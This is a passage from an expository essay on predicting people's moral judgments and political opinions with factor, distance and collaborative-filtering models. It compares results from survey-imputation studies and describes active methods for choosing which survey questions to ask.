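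Over and Greenberg ran a separate regression for each participant to estimate how much weight that person gave each principle. In matrix factorization terms, they fixed the item factors in advance and solved only for the person factors. They ruled out negative weights because they doubted that real people think causing more suffering makes an act better. They then dropped principles that were vague or added little, until 15 remained.

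The median R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing a person's average rating, and 1 means they were perfect. Since the mean is well below the median, the model must have done much worse for some people than for most. More than half the participants had positive weights on eight or fewer of the 15 dimensions, and nobody had more than 13. Different people relied on different dimensions, so describing the whole group takes more dimensions than describing any one person.

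One scenario shows how the weights can account for disagreement. A car kills Poe's dog, and Poe, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. Of the 118 people who rated this, 26 percent gave it a 5, and 8 percent gave it a 0. In their longer report, *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, Over and Greenberg compare people who had positive weights on both impurity and social taboos with people who had zero on both. The first group's average rating was 4.2, and the second group's was 1.5. The second group had only 15 people, and the comparison is slightly circular if people's ratings of this scenario helped set their weights.

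An R² of 0.47 may also overstate how much the model learned about individuals. Nearly everyone thinks stealing an elderly person's life savings is worse than complimenting a grandchild's smile, so predicting each scenario's average rating for every person would probably also give an R² well above zero.

### How loosely political opinions hang together

The classic evidence against structure is Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He defined constraint as how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. To measure it, he compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public, using similar questions about issues such as federal housing, aid to education and foreign aid. The table gives the average strength of association between answers, where 0 means none and 1 is the maximum.

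| Association between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' views on domestic and foreign issues were more closely tied to each other than the public's views on two domestic issues were. Converse thought the public's answers were too disorganized to justify running a factor analysis, the standard technique for finding latent factors. Some answers even conflicted with each other. People who wanted more government welfare services also tended to insist more on cutting taxes, which pay for those services.

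Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, replied that much of this apparent incoherence is measurement error. If two opinions correlate at 0.5, but half of the variation in each survey answer is noise, the answers will correlate at only 0.25. Averaging many questions about the same broad area cancels much of the noise. If ten questions about the economy correlate at 0.25 with each other, about 77 percent of the variation in their average reflects what they have in common. Using such averages, Ansolabehere and colleagues found much more stable views.

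This is a good reply to the charge that most people have no real political views, but it is less helpful for predicting one particular answer. Averaging cancels the noise, but it also cancels views specific to one question, such as the fiscal conservative's support for unemployment benefits. That person might give the same answer every time. Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish a stable exception like this from noise, because only the noise changes from one occasion to the next.

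Marble and Tyler separately tested how many dimensions political views have and how tightly those dimensions constrain people's answers. They did this by checking how well models predicted answers withheld from the models. They found no evidence that several dimensions predicted answers better than one, for either US politicians or the public. Extra dimensions could make predictions worse than those of a model with no person factors. But the single dimension predicted politicians' choices much better than the public's. Politicians' survey answers were nearly as predictable as their votes in Congress, so the gap didn't come mainly from the difference between surveys and votes.

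So the evidence from US politics supports the claim that people share a few dimensions, but gives little support to the claim that those dimensions determine most of an ordinary person's answers. Some of what looks idiosyncratic in Marble and Tyler's data may be the random error that Ansolabehere and colleagues describe. Moral judgments could also behave differently from policy views, because parties have spent decades bundling policies together but don't campaign on questions like whether Poe may eat the dog.

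### "The law is about right as it stands"

The algebra that turned distances into a product of factors relied on having exactly two options. Now suppose a survey asks whether immigration law is about right. One person wants much looser rules, sits at −2 on a line, and answers "no". A second is content, sits at 0, and answers "yes". A third wants much stricter rules, sits at 2, and answers "no".

No model with a single factor can fit these answers. Such a model scores each person as an offset plus the question's factor times the person's position. This gives a straight line, so the score at 0 is always halfway between the scores at −2 and 2 and can't be higher than both. The best-fitting line is flat, which makes the question look unrelated to immigration views.

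A distance model avoids this problem. In a simple one from *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021), the probability of "yes" is e^(−½*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the person and the statement. With the statement at 0, the probability is 1 for the contented person and about 0.14 for each of the others. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) describes a related model with a "yes" position between two "no" positions. If one of the "no" positions moves infinitely far away, this model becomes the ordinary factor model.

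Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Ends Against the Middle* tested a distance model on 2,621 people's answers to ten statements about immigration, including some that people could reject from either side. Under the standard model, two of the moderate statements provided almost no information, while the distance model accounted for disagreement from both ends. The overall gain was small. The distance model predicted 45 percent of answers on a five-point scale correctly, against 43 percent for the standard model, and the two sets of estimated positions correlated at 0.94. It helped most with strong opinions, correctly predicting 68 percent of "strongly disagree" answers instead of 54 percent.

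The same pattern occurs on the US Supreme Court. In a 2015 case about a Maryland tax, the conservative justices Scalia and Thomas and the liberal justices Ginsburg and Kagan all dissented, so a table of votes shows them on the same side. Scalia and Thomas thought the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling did not exist, while Ginsburg and Kagan accepted the doctrine but thought the majority had applied it too strictly.

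Matrix factorization can get around the problem by adding a factor equal to the square of each person's position. The three people would have 4, 0 and 4 on this factor, and a negative weight on it would produce the right answers. But an analyst might then mistake extremity for a separate value. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) cites a mathematical result showing that a standard factor method finds two components in distance-type answers when there is really one. The review also notes that questionnaire designers usually leave out moderate statements because these complicate scoring. Some of the neat structure in published scales may therefore come from the choice of questions.

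### Two vegetarians

Ana is a vegetarian because she objects to killing animals, and Ben is one because he thinks meat is bad for his heart. Both say they wouldn't eat beef, chicken or bacon. Then a survey asks whether they would eat cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughter. Ana says yes, but Ben says no because he expects it to be just as bad for his heart.

Suppose two factors affect whether people refuse meat: concern for health and concern for animals. Ana scores 0 on health and 1 on animals, while Ben scores 1 and 0. Refusing beef depends equally on both factors, so its weights are 1 and 1, and the products add up to 1 for both people. Refusing cultured meat depends only on health, so its weights are 1 and 0, and the total is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben. If every earlier question was like the one about beef, the fitting procedure would find a single "avoids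 meat" factor, which could not distinguish Ana from Ben.

Telling Ana and Ben apart requires a new question, such as one about leather shoes, which Ana would probably object to and Ben wouldn't. Having a million more people answer the same questions wouldn't help. The rank of a table therefore depends on the questions as well as the people, and a low rank may only mean that nobody has yet asked the questions on which people with different motives disagree. New technologies tend to raise such questions, so old answers are a risky guide to how people will answer them.

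### Values that resist trade-offs

Some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Psychologists call the values behind such prohibitions sacred or protected values. These values are hard to represent with factor models because such models add up considerations, so enough of one can always outweigh another.

Suppose someone thinks it is never acceptable to frame an innocent person, even to stop a deadly riot, but otherwise wants to save as many lives as possible. A weighted sum might score framing someone as the number of lives saved minus *W*, and predict "acceptable" if the result is positive. If the survey asks about 5, 50 and 500 lives, then *W* = 501 fits every answer. But at 5,000 lives, the model wrongly predicts "acceptable". Any finite *W* fails at some number of lives. The usual penalty on large weights makes the model fail at a smaller number, because it favors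 the smallest *W* that fits the answers reasonably well.

A better model for this person would check for prohibited acts first and add up the other considerations only if it found none. Food delivery apps can do something similar for vegetarians by removing meat dishes before ranking the rest. But it is hard to work out which prohibitions a person has, and ratings are a poor guide because the top rating could mean "never, under any circumstances" or just "very bad". In Over and Greenberg's study, 18 percent of all ratings were exactly 5, the top of the scale.

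Baron and Leshner (2000) found that people who said they would never trade off a value often became willing to when the harm was small or unlikely, so a weighted sum with a large weight might describe them fairly well. But people can also object to the weighing itself. Philip Tetlock and colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital money. Participants thought less of an administrator who chose the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. A model could correctly predict which choice such people favor and still misdescribe how they think one ought to decide.

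### Predictions, explanations and reasons

A few factors might predict a person's answers, explain them, or be the person's own reasons for giving them. These are separate claims that need different evidence, so a good fit to the answers is not enough to show that the factors are the person's values.

Testing a set of factors on hidden answers shows only how well the factors predict. Bergner and colleagues describe the model that predicts best as "maximally predictive, but not necessarily explanatory". One reason is that many sets of factors give identical predictions. In the study by Navajas and colleagues, the first dimension linked putting public health first with favoring younger patients over older ones and human lives over animals. The second linked putting public health first with protecting older patients and animals. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, one becomes roughly "public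 health over other goods" and the other "young humans over everyone else". This changes the account of what people care about without changing any of the predictions.

Evidence from outside the table can support one account over another. Participants in that study also took a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm some people to help others, and equal concern for everyone's wellbeing. The first dimension correlated only with willingness to harm, and the second only with equal concern. This supports the original axes, although the correlations were modest and don't show that either attitude produces the answers.

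Researchers can test an explanation of why opinions correlate by changing one opinion and seeing whether related opinions follow. Converse called this dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green (2022) found that dynamic constraint was lacking even among political elites, whose opinions do correlate. One of their experiments suggests that elites' opinions may correlate because elites are more likely to be criticized for inconsistent positions. If so, a left–right factor could predict a politician's view on carbon taxes mainly because colleagues enforce a consistent set of positions.

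Ordinary people can also adopt a set of political positions without learning the arguments for them. Converse distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. He noted that the American temperance movement, which by the 1960s seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier. A factor that grouped temperance with other conservative causes would have predicted people's views well in the 1960s but badly in the earlier period, even if the arguments against drink had stayed the same.

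A model can also predict a person's moral judgments well while leaving out their reasons. Over and Greenberg dropped physical pain from their list because it improved predictions for very few people once the other principles were in the model. Many participants would surely still say that hurting someone is wrong because it hurts. Acts that cause pain usually also cause emotional distress or harm vulnerable people, so those principles could already account for pain's effect in the regression.

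Asking people for their reasons doesn't always settle the matter, because some people are sure of a verdict, such as that Poe was wrong to eat the dog, but can't say why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. If a model attributes the verdict to a dislike of impurity, the person might recognize that as what they had been trying to say, or they might decide that disgust is a bad reason to condemn anyone and change their answer.

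## How accurately unanswered value questions can be filled in

A model that leaves out people's reasons may still predict their missing answers well. Several teams have tested this by hiding some of the answers in large surveys of values and opinions, then predicting them from the rest. Their best methods are more accurate than guessing the average answer, though usually by less than the headline scores suggest.

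### Hidden answers from 57 countries

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust, and right and wrong. In *Imputing Missing Answers in the World Values Survey*, Golubovikj, Kavšek and Tkalčič (2022) took 84,638 people's answers to 274 of its questions, hid 10 to 50 percent of the answers at random, and tried several ways of filling them in, one country at a time. Golubovikj's (2022) master's thesis of the same name describes the methods more fully and gives the error for each question.

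The baseline was the country's average answer to the question. Nearest neighbors used the answers of the 64 most similar people in the country. Item-to-item filtering used the person's own answers to the seven most similar questions. Regression used a separate equation for each question to predict the person's answer from their answers to all the other questions. The last method was a form of matrix factorization. The table covers questions with four or more ordered options, which Golubovikj and colleagues rescaled to run from 1 to 3.

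| Method | Mean absolute error | Against country average | Mean squared error | Against country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 0.508 | 13% worse | 0.376 | 19% worse |
| Country average | 0.449 | – | 0.317 | – |
| Matrix factorization | 0.412 | 8% better | 0.371 | 17% worse |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.393 | 12% better | 0.259 | 18% better |
| Item-to-item filtering | 0.381 | 15% better | 0.268 | 16% better |
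| Regression | 0.360 | 20% better | 0.230 | 27% better |

On a ten-point question, regression would be off by about 1.6 points on average, and the country average by 2.0. Regression's advantage shrank as more answers were hidden, from a 24 percent cut in absolute error with a tenth hidden to 15 percent with half hidden. Someone who has answered thirty of five thousand questions would be much harder to predict than anyone in this test.

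Factorization did badly, but Golubovikj filled every empty cell with a 0 before factorizing, whereas the method described earlier fits only the recorded cells. A decision tree then corrected the result. The scale starts at 1, so with half the answers hidden, about half of the numbers the model was fitted to were made up and below the scale's minimum. Factorization fitted only to the recorded cells might have come much closer to regression in accuracy.

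The two error measures also give different results for factorization. The survey's first question, on how important family is in life, illustrates why, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 90 percent say "very important" (1 on the rescaled scale) and the rest choose the next option (1.67). Always guessing "very important" gives a mean absolute error of 0.067. Always guessing the average, 1.067, is never exactly right and gives 0.12. The actual absolute errors on this question were 0.068 for factorization and 0.116 for the country average. On squared error, the average did better. The right baseline for absolute error is the median, which Golubovikj and colleagues didn't test, so factorization's 8 percent gain could easily disappear against it. The squared errors are a fairer comparison here.

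Another simple baseline, the average answer plus an offset for each person, is also missing. Offsets accounted for much of the predictive accuracy in the Netflix data, so some of regression's gain here may come from how each person tends to use the scale.

For questions with two or three options, the baseline of guessing the country's most common answer was right 70.8 percent of the time. Nearest neighbors was right 73.4 percent of the time. The other methods did worse than the baseline: 69.4 percent for factorization, 67.0 percent for item-to-item filtering, and 61.8 percent for regression, which rounded its predictions to the nearest option. Nearest neighbors made about one fewer error for every eleven the baseline made.

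### Half a century of American opinion

The General Social Survey has sampled Americans since 1972, but 60 percent of its questions appear in only one year. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used data from 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, which they reduced to two possible answers each. To test how well missing answers could be predicted, they hid single answers, then all answers to a question in a given year, and then all answers to a question in every year.

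Kim and Lee's model describes each person, question and year with a list of 50 numbers. The lists for people and years are learned from the answers, much like latent factors. The list for a question comes from its wording, which they passed through a language model called Alpaca-7B. A small neural network then combines the three lists to estimate the probability that the person would answer "yes" to the question that year.

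For single hidden answers, the model had an AUC of 0.868, barely above the 0.856 of plain matrix factorization. The gap was wider for hidden years, at 0.862 against 0.807. A second comparison in the paper puts these last two scores at 0.829 and 0.728, so the size of the gap depends on how the test is done. The model had an AUC of 0.83 with 50 questions and peaked at 0.88 with 200, so it didn't need thousands of answers per person.

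Only part of these high scores comes from knowing the person. In a test on the hidden years, Kim and Lee shuffled the people, so that the model predicted each person's answers from a stranger's profile. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, so the model kept about 60 percent of its advantage over guessing. When they shuffled the questions instead, the AUC fell to 0.509, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The baseline to beat is the AUC of each question's average answer, which Kim and Lee don't report. It would probably be above 0.720, because a stranger's profile adds errors that an average doesn't have.

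Estimating answers for years when the survey didn't ask a question is more useful for tracing public opinion over time than for predicting individuals' answers. The survey used one wording of a question about whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry in seven years between 2006 and 2018. The model's estimates for earlier years show support rising gradually, much as other organizations' polls from the 1990s onward do. Across 624 such comparisons, for years when the survey hadn't asked the question, the model's percentages had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the outside polls and differed from them by an average of 12 percentage points. Where the survey had asked, its own results had a correlation of 0.82 with the outside polls and an average difference of 11 points, so the model matched other pollsters almost as well as the real survey did.

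### A graph of people and answers

A language model may not be necessary when other people have already answered the question. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) compares language models with a graph, a network of points joined by links. The graph has a point for each person, each demographic group and each possible answer, so "yes" and "no" to banning hen cages would be separate points. Links join people to their groups and to the answers they gave. The method fills in a person's missing answer by predicting which answer that person should be linked to.

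Each point gets a list of numbers. Every person starts with the same list, while training adjusts the starting lists for groups and answers. In each round, the model recalculates every point's list from its own list and those of its neighbors. After one round, Dana's list reflects her groups and her answers. After two, it also reflects the other people who gave those answers, because each answer's list drew on theirs in the first round. The model then scores each option by taking the dot product of its list with Dana's. If "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 0.2, the probability of "yes", ignoring a scaling factor, is e^1.2/(e^1.2 + e^0.2), or 73 percent.

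This last step is the same as in matrix factorization. But factorization fits a separate list for each person, while the graph model calculates everyone's list by the same rule. The graph model can therefore produce a list for someone who has answered nothing, as long as their groups are known.

Suh and colleagues tested this on Pew opinion polls (76,000 Americans and 500 questions) and on Twin-2K, for which 2,000 people answered 150 questions about economic preferences, cognitive biases and personality for research on digital twins. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method predicted correctly. "Demographics only" refers to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, using traits such as age and gender.

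| Test | Method | Opinion polls | Twin-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random guessing | 27.9 | 35.1 |
| Missing answers | Demographics only | 50.2 | 61.9 |
| Missing answers | Matrix factorization | 52.1 | 62.8 |
| Missing answers | Best language model | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| Missing answers | Graph | 57.0 | 66.6 |
| New people | Demographics only | 50.2 | 61.6 |
| New people | Best language model | 50.5 | 61.9 |
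| New people | Graph | 50.7 | 62.5 |
| New questions | Best language model | 51.8 | 60.8 |
| New questions | Graph | 50.1 | 60.4 |
| Retest | Same person asked again | – | 81.7 |

Random guessing is too easy to beat, so the demographic method is a better baseline. The table has no row for always picking the most common answer, but the demographic method should do at least about as well as that. Knowing 40 percent of a person's other answers added 6.8 points over the demographic method on the polls and 4.7 on Twin-2K. That is a real gain, but on Twin-2K the graph covered only about a quarter of the distance between the demographic method and asking the person again. Suh and colleagues treat the retest as an upper limit, but the kidney study found that a perfect predictor of people's usual choices would beat a retest, so there is even more room to improve.

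For new people, the graph model can use only demographics, and it did less than one point better than XGBoost. A better model doesn't help much when there is so little information about the person.

The language models in the table were trained on survey answers, and without that training they did much worse. The best prompting method reached 48 percent on the missing poll answers, less than demographics alone gave, even though it could use eight of the person's earlier answers. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Suh and colleagues report that the overall pattern was the same with other models, including leading commercial ones.

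The graph and the best language model mostly failed on the same answers. On the missing poll answers, both were right 53.4 percent of the time and both were wrong 39.6 percent of the time, so only one was right in the remaining 7 percent. If better modeling were all that was needed, two such different methods would probably fail on different answers more often. Many of the shared errors may involve answers that people would change if asked again, or answers they gave for reasons that the other questions don't cover.

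### Why a new question is so much harder

When Kim and Lee hid every answer to a question, the AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.701. In the graph study, accuracy on the polls fell from 57 to about 50 percent.

Suppose nobody has ever surveyed Americans about cages for laying hens. Part of a model's task is to estimate from the wording alone how many people would support a ban, which is the question's offset. Answers to other questions about animals might indicate that the topic divides people, but not whether support is at 35 percent or 65. If the survey had asked the same question in a different year, a few thousand answers would have settled this almost completely. In Kim and Lee's results, 74 percent of the model's estimates of national opinion were within 5 percentage points of the truth for hidden years, compared with only 17.5 percent for questions it had never seen.

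The model also has to estimate the question's factors, which determine who would say yes. Supporters of a ban might be people who favor environmental rules, people who distrust large companies, or people who grew up on small farms. The question's wording doesn't reliably show which. In the graph that Suh and colleagues trained on people's answers, calling illegal immigration "a top priority" was close to calling climate change "not too important", because the same people tend to say both. The language model's internal numbers instead grouped the "top priority" answers together, whatever the topic. To handle new questions, Suh and colleagues had to learn how to translate the language model's numbers into the graph's, using at most 500 questions.

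Even these tests were probably too easy. Kim and Lee removed questions at random, which left closely related ones in the training data, and they warn that the results may not extend to topics the survey has never covered. When they asked GPT-4o directly, it got 70.3 percent of answers right, slightly more than their own model's 67.2 percent. But the prompt included the person's answers to the ten questions most correlated with the new one, and nobody could identify those ten until people had answered the new question.

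However, better language models should help most with new questions, because knowledge of how people talk about a topic can partly replace missing answers. In Kim and Lee's test, the AUC rose from 0.573 with a small older language model to 0.661 with a larger one and 0.701 with Alpaca-7B. All three date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

### One best guess or a realistic spread

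The strategy that best predicts individual answers can misrepresent the group. Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents support a ban on hen cages, and a model has no information that helps distinguish supporters from opponents. Its most accurate strategy is to predict "yes" for everyone, which is right 60 percent of the time but makes the town look unanimous. If the model instead predicts "yes" for each person with a probability of 60 percent, the predictions show roughly the right division of opinion, but accuracy drops to 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²).

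In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) took 500 people for each of 140 Pew questions, removed half of the answers, and filled them in using demographics and political ideology. They then estimated how strongly the answers were related to ideology, and checked whether the 95 percent confidence interval contained the value from the complete data. With a sound method, the interval should contain that value about 95 percent of the time.

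Predictive mean matching, an old statistical method, was the most dependable. It finds people with similar predicted answers, copies the real answer of one of them, and repeats the process to show how uncertain the result is. When Holtdirk and colleagues removed answers at random, its intervals contained the right value 96 percent of the time. A method based on decision trees predicted individual answers best (measured by macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones), but its intervals contained the right value only 80 percent of the time. For the language model gpt-oss-120b, given 100 similar respondents as examples, the figure was 91 percent. Leaving out everyone with a missing answer worked about as well as any of these methods, so filling in the blanks gained little for this purpose.

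All these methods do worse when people skip a question because of what their answer would be, for example because their view is unpopular. In this condition, predictive mean matching fell to 88 percent and gpt-oss-120b to 87.5 percent. Real blanks often aren't random. In the World Values Survey, 84 percent of people had at least one blank, and Golubovikj found that the blanks cluster around particular questions. Because the test on that survey hid answers at random, its error rates apply to people who were willing to answer, and those who skipped questions may be harder to predict.

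The language models were also less dependable on some topics than others. Across the 14 Pew surveys, the lowest figure was 86 percent for predictive mean matching, 76 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and 50 percent for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. The lowest values were for surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership, topics where people might most want to know how opinions divide.

Kim and Lee's model captures differences between groups, such as liberals and conservatives, but makes people within most groups look more alike than they are. When predicting one person's answer, the simplest remedy is again to report a probability instead of a single answer.

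### Values from Likes and web browsing

Some researchers have tried to predict values without asking people about them. The best-known study of this general kind, *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used a method close to matrix factorization. They reduced a table of people and their Likes to 100 factors, then used the factors to predict each trait. The model told Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85.

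Party is easier to predict than values, however, because people openly Like politicians and partisan pages, and a test that includes only Democrats and Republicans leaves out everyone in between. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) mention two earlier attempts to predict Schwartz's values, one from Facebook Likes and the other from the words people used on social media, and both scored low.

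Kalimeri and colleagues tried predicting values from a broader record of behavior. They recruited 7,633 people who closely matched the US population in age, gender, education and income. For a month, 5,008 of them shared their web browsing on a computer and 2,625 shared their phone use. All of them filled in questionnaires on the five moral foundations and Schwartz's ten values. Their models predicted demographic traits well but did worse on moral foundations and values. The researchers conclude that the results are "still far from unveiling individuals' psychological fabric".

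A likely reason is that people with different values often do the same things online. Ana and Ben, the two vegetarians, might visit the same recipe sites. Their browsing records might easily show that they are vegetarians, and perhaps indicate their ages, without showing which of them cares about animals. Their answers to one question about leather shoes could be more informative on that point than a month of recipe browsing. Noise in the questionnaires probably isn't the main reason, because the items on care and fairness agreed with each other reasonably well (a reliability of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

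### Which value questions are predictable

Averaging the errors in Golubovikj's thesis by topic shows that some kinds of question are much easier to fill in than others.

| Topic | Questions | Error, country average | Error, regression | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions | 26 | 0.452 | 0.329 | 27% |
| Ethical values | 23 | 0.421 | 0.323 | 23% |
| Economic values | 5 | 0.511 | 0.461 | 10% |

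The questions about institutions ask how much confidence people have in the police, the courts, the press and so on. Someone who distrusts parliament and the government probably distrusts political parties too, so each answer is closely related to many others. Most of the ethical questions ask whether an act is ever justifiable. For question 182, which is about homosexuality (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024), regression cut the error by 27 percent, from 0.410 to 0.301, presumably because the answer correlates with views on religion and on other sexual matters.

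The economic questions have fewer questions related to them, and their answers are more weakly correlated, much as Converse found for the public's views on domestic policy. Someone may want incomes to be more equal and also think that competition is good, and neither answer helps much in predicting the other. People within a country also differ a lot on these questions, so the average is a poor prediction and regression doesn't improve on it by much.

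Closely related questions matter less when a model has seen answers to the question itself from another year. In one such test, Kim and Lee removed the 50 questions most correlated with the one on same-sex marriage, and the AUC dropped only slightly. A question's link to political ideology was the strongest predictor of how well their model handled it, but this link explained only about 5 percent of the differences in performance between questions. Many questions with little connection to politics were predictable too.

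Models are most accurate on questions where nearly everyone agrees, but there they can improve little on guessing the most common answer. Contested questions leave more room for improvement, though some of the variation in answers is noise, as with the hard pairs in the kidney study. The best candidates for prediction are questions on which people disagree with each other but each person answers consistently, and which are related to questions already asked. Views on homosexuality may qualify, but a close call between two kidney patients doesn't.

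Some people are also easier to predict than others. In the hidden-years test, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those who hadn't finished high school. Strong partisans were more predictable than independents, and white respondents were more predictable than racial minorities. Matrix factorization, which doesn't use the wording of questions, showed similar gaps, so biases in the language model's training text are probably not the main cause. Kim and Lee suggest instead that some groups' opinions are less tightly connected to one another, although for Black respondents they also cite the small number in the survey.

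Finally, their model did worse on questions with many blanks, which included "don't know" answers, refusals, and cases where the question didn't apply. If this pattern holds for values, the answers people are least willing or able to give will also be among the hardest to predict.

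## Predicting for a new person or a new question

The cold start problem arises with both new people and new questions. If Dana has just joined a survey site, her row of the table is blank, and a new question that nobody has answered has a blank column. Collaborative filtering fails differently in each case, so the two need different remedies.

In matrix factorization, the penalty keeps Dana's offset and factors at zero until she answers something. The prediction is then the overall mean plus the question's offset (μ + bᵢ), which is roughly the average answer to the question. This is a sensible guess, though it is the same for every newcomer for a given question. For a new question, the question's offset and factors are zero, so the prediction is μ + bᵤ, or how Dana tends to answer questions in general. The model would therefore predict the same answer from her to every new question, whether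 it is about caging hens or torturing prisoners.

### Describing a new question

One remedy is to describe the new item and compare it with older ones. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) describes films by their actors. Its model learns a small number of hidden classes, which might correspond to styles of film, and how strongly each person and each actor is linked to each class. For a new film, the model keeps those links fixed and estimates which classes best fit the cast. A moral question could similarly be described by its topic, its wording and the people who stand to be harmed.

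Schein and colleagues hid every rating of 331 MovieLens films and tried to predict which of 943 users had rated them. Their model's AUC was 0.743 when they pooled all the predictions, but a rule that ignored the films and ranked people by how many films they had rated got 0.747. They also tried to predict which ratings would be four stars or more. The better of two content methods got 0.632, while using each person's average rating got 0.662. As with the survey questions, pooling let a method score well by predicting easy differences, but here those differences were between people.

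When Schein and colleagues instead recommended the same number of films to everyone, those simple rules could do no better than chance (0.5). The better content method scored 0.637 for predicting who had rated a film and 0.598 for predicting who had liked it, so knowing a film's cast helps only a little.

Richer descriptions of a new item help predict what people will think of it, but actual ratings help more. In *Recommending new movies* (2009), Pilászy and Tikk used methods that could handle 140,000 descriptive features of the Netflix Prize films, but they found that ten ratings of a new film predicted other people's opinions of it better than its description did.

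The equivalent for a new survey question is to ask some people before predicting everyone else's answers. Kim and Lee's language-model method rarely came within 5 percentage points of national opinion on questions it had not been trained on. A random sample of 100 people would come that close about 73 percent of the time if opinion were evenly split, and more often if it were lopsided. Newer language models may come closer, but surveying 100 people costs little and also begins to show which kinds of people say yes.

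### Choosing what to ask a new person

A system can ask a new person a few questions, just as film sites ask new users to rate a few films. GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, tested how well this works in *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*. Even the best method usually needed two or three ratings from a person to predict more accurately than the film's average rating, and at least four to do better than that average adjusted for how generously the person rates. Item-to-item filtering needed at least 13 ratings to do better than the plain average, and after 19 it was still less accurate than the adjusted one.

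More ratings improve the predictions but also burden the user more, a tension that Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin describe as unresolved. It therefore makes sense to ask the most informative questions first. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding them.

The method starts with a prior, which is a best guess about the new person's factors and a measure of its uncertainty. Both come from people who have already taken the survey. After each answer, the method updates the guess and reduces the uncertainty. It then selects the unasked question that would leave the least uncertainty.

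The calculation is short when there is only one factor. A question's loading is its number on that factor, and the noise variance is how much answers vary for reasons other than the factor.

new variance = 1 / (1/old variance + loading²/noise variance)

Suppose the person's factor has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. A question with a loading of 1 would cut the factor's variance to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A question with a loading of 0.5 would cut it only to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The method therefore selects the first question. Four questions like the second would be needed to cut the variance to 0.5.

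If the person's answer is 1, the estimate of their factor moves from 0 to 0.5. It moves only halfway because the prior and the answer are equally uncertain. This pull toward the average, called shrinkage, weakens as the person answers more questions.

With several factors, the method adds up their variances. For example, there might be two factors, each with a variance of 1, where question A has a loading of 1 on the first and question B has a loading of 0.8 on the second. Asking A would leave a total variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and asking B would leave 1 + 0.61 = 1.61, so the method selects A first. After that, another question like A would leave 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, while B would leave 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11. The method now selects B, despite its lower loading, because the second factor has more remaining variance.

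But the method can reduce uncertainty only about factors that earlier questions revealed. If those questions were all like the one about beef, it would have no basis for choosing a question about leather shoes for Ana and Ben.

### What a person's groups are worth

A person's age, gender, education or country can also provide a starting guess, called a demographic prior. If people's groups account for a fifth of the variation in a factor, knowing someone's groups reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8, the same amount as one answer to the weaker question above.

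Zhang and colleagues tested this on an election survey by giving the model 23 background items about each person, including party, religion and education, without counting them as questions. This reduced errors early on, but the advantage was gone by about the seventeenth question. After that, the model did slightly better without the background items, because fitting them had distorted the question factors.

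A demographic prior also makes the model's predictions differ for people who have given the same answers. Suppose two equally large groups have average factors of 0.45 and −0.45, with a variance of 0.8 within each. One person from each group answers 1 to a question with a loading of 1. The model then estimates their factors at about 0.69 and 0.19, so more than half of the original gap remains. After five such answers, a fifth of it remains. This may be tolerable if the prediction is only used to choose the next question, but people could reasonably object if someone acted on it.

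### Half as many questions about politics

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, using 38 questions that 64,600 Americans answered in 2016. They learned the question factors from half of the people. For the other half, they revealed answers one at a time and predicted some of the rest.

Four factors gave lower errors than two, but eight were no better than four. The method needed about five questions to predict as well as ten asked in random order, and a little over ten to match twenty. Once people had answered two-thirds of the questions, the order no longer mattered.

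The most informative question was whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The first ten also included several questions each on immigration, abortion and the environment. Answers on these topics are closely tied to party, so a few can predict many others. In the 2018 survey, the first question was whether Brett Kavanaugh should join the Supreme Court. That question is now dated, so a list of informative questions needs regular updating.

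Zhang and colleagues interpreted the four factors from 2016 as follows.

| Factor | What it seemed to capture |
|---|---|
| 1 | Democratic versus Republican policies |
| 2 | Policies that both parties' voters support, such as background checks for gun buyers, versus unpopular ones |
| 3 | Support for green policies together with opposition to abortion and gay marriage |
| 4 | Support for green policies and abortion rights together with tougher policies on crime and immigration |

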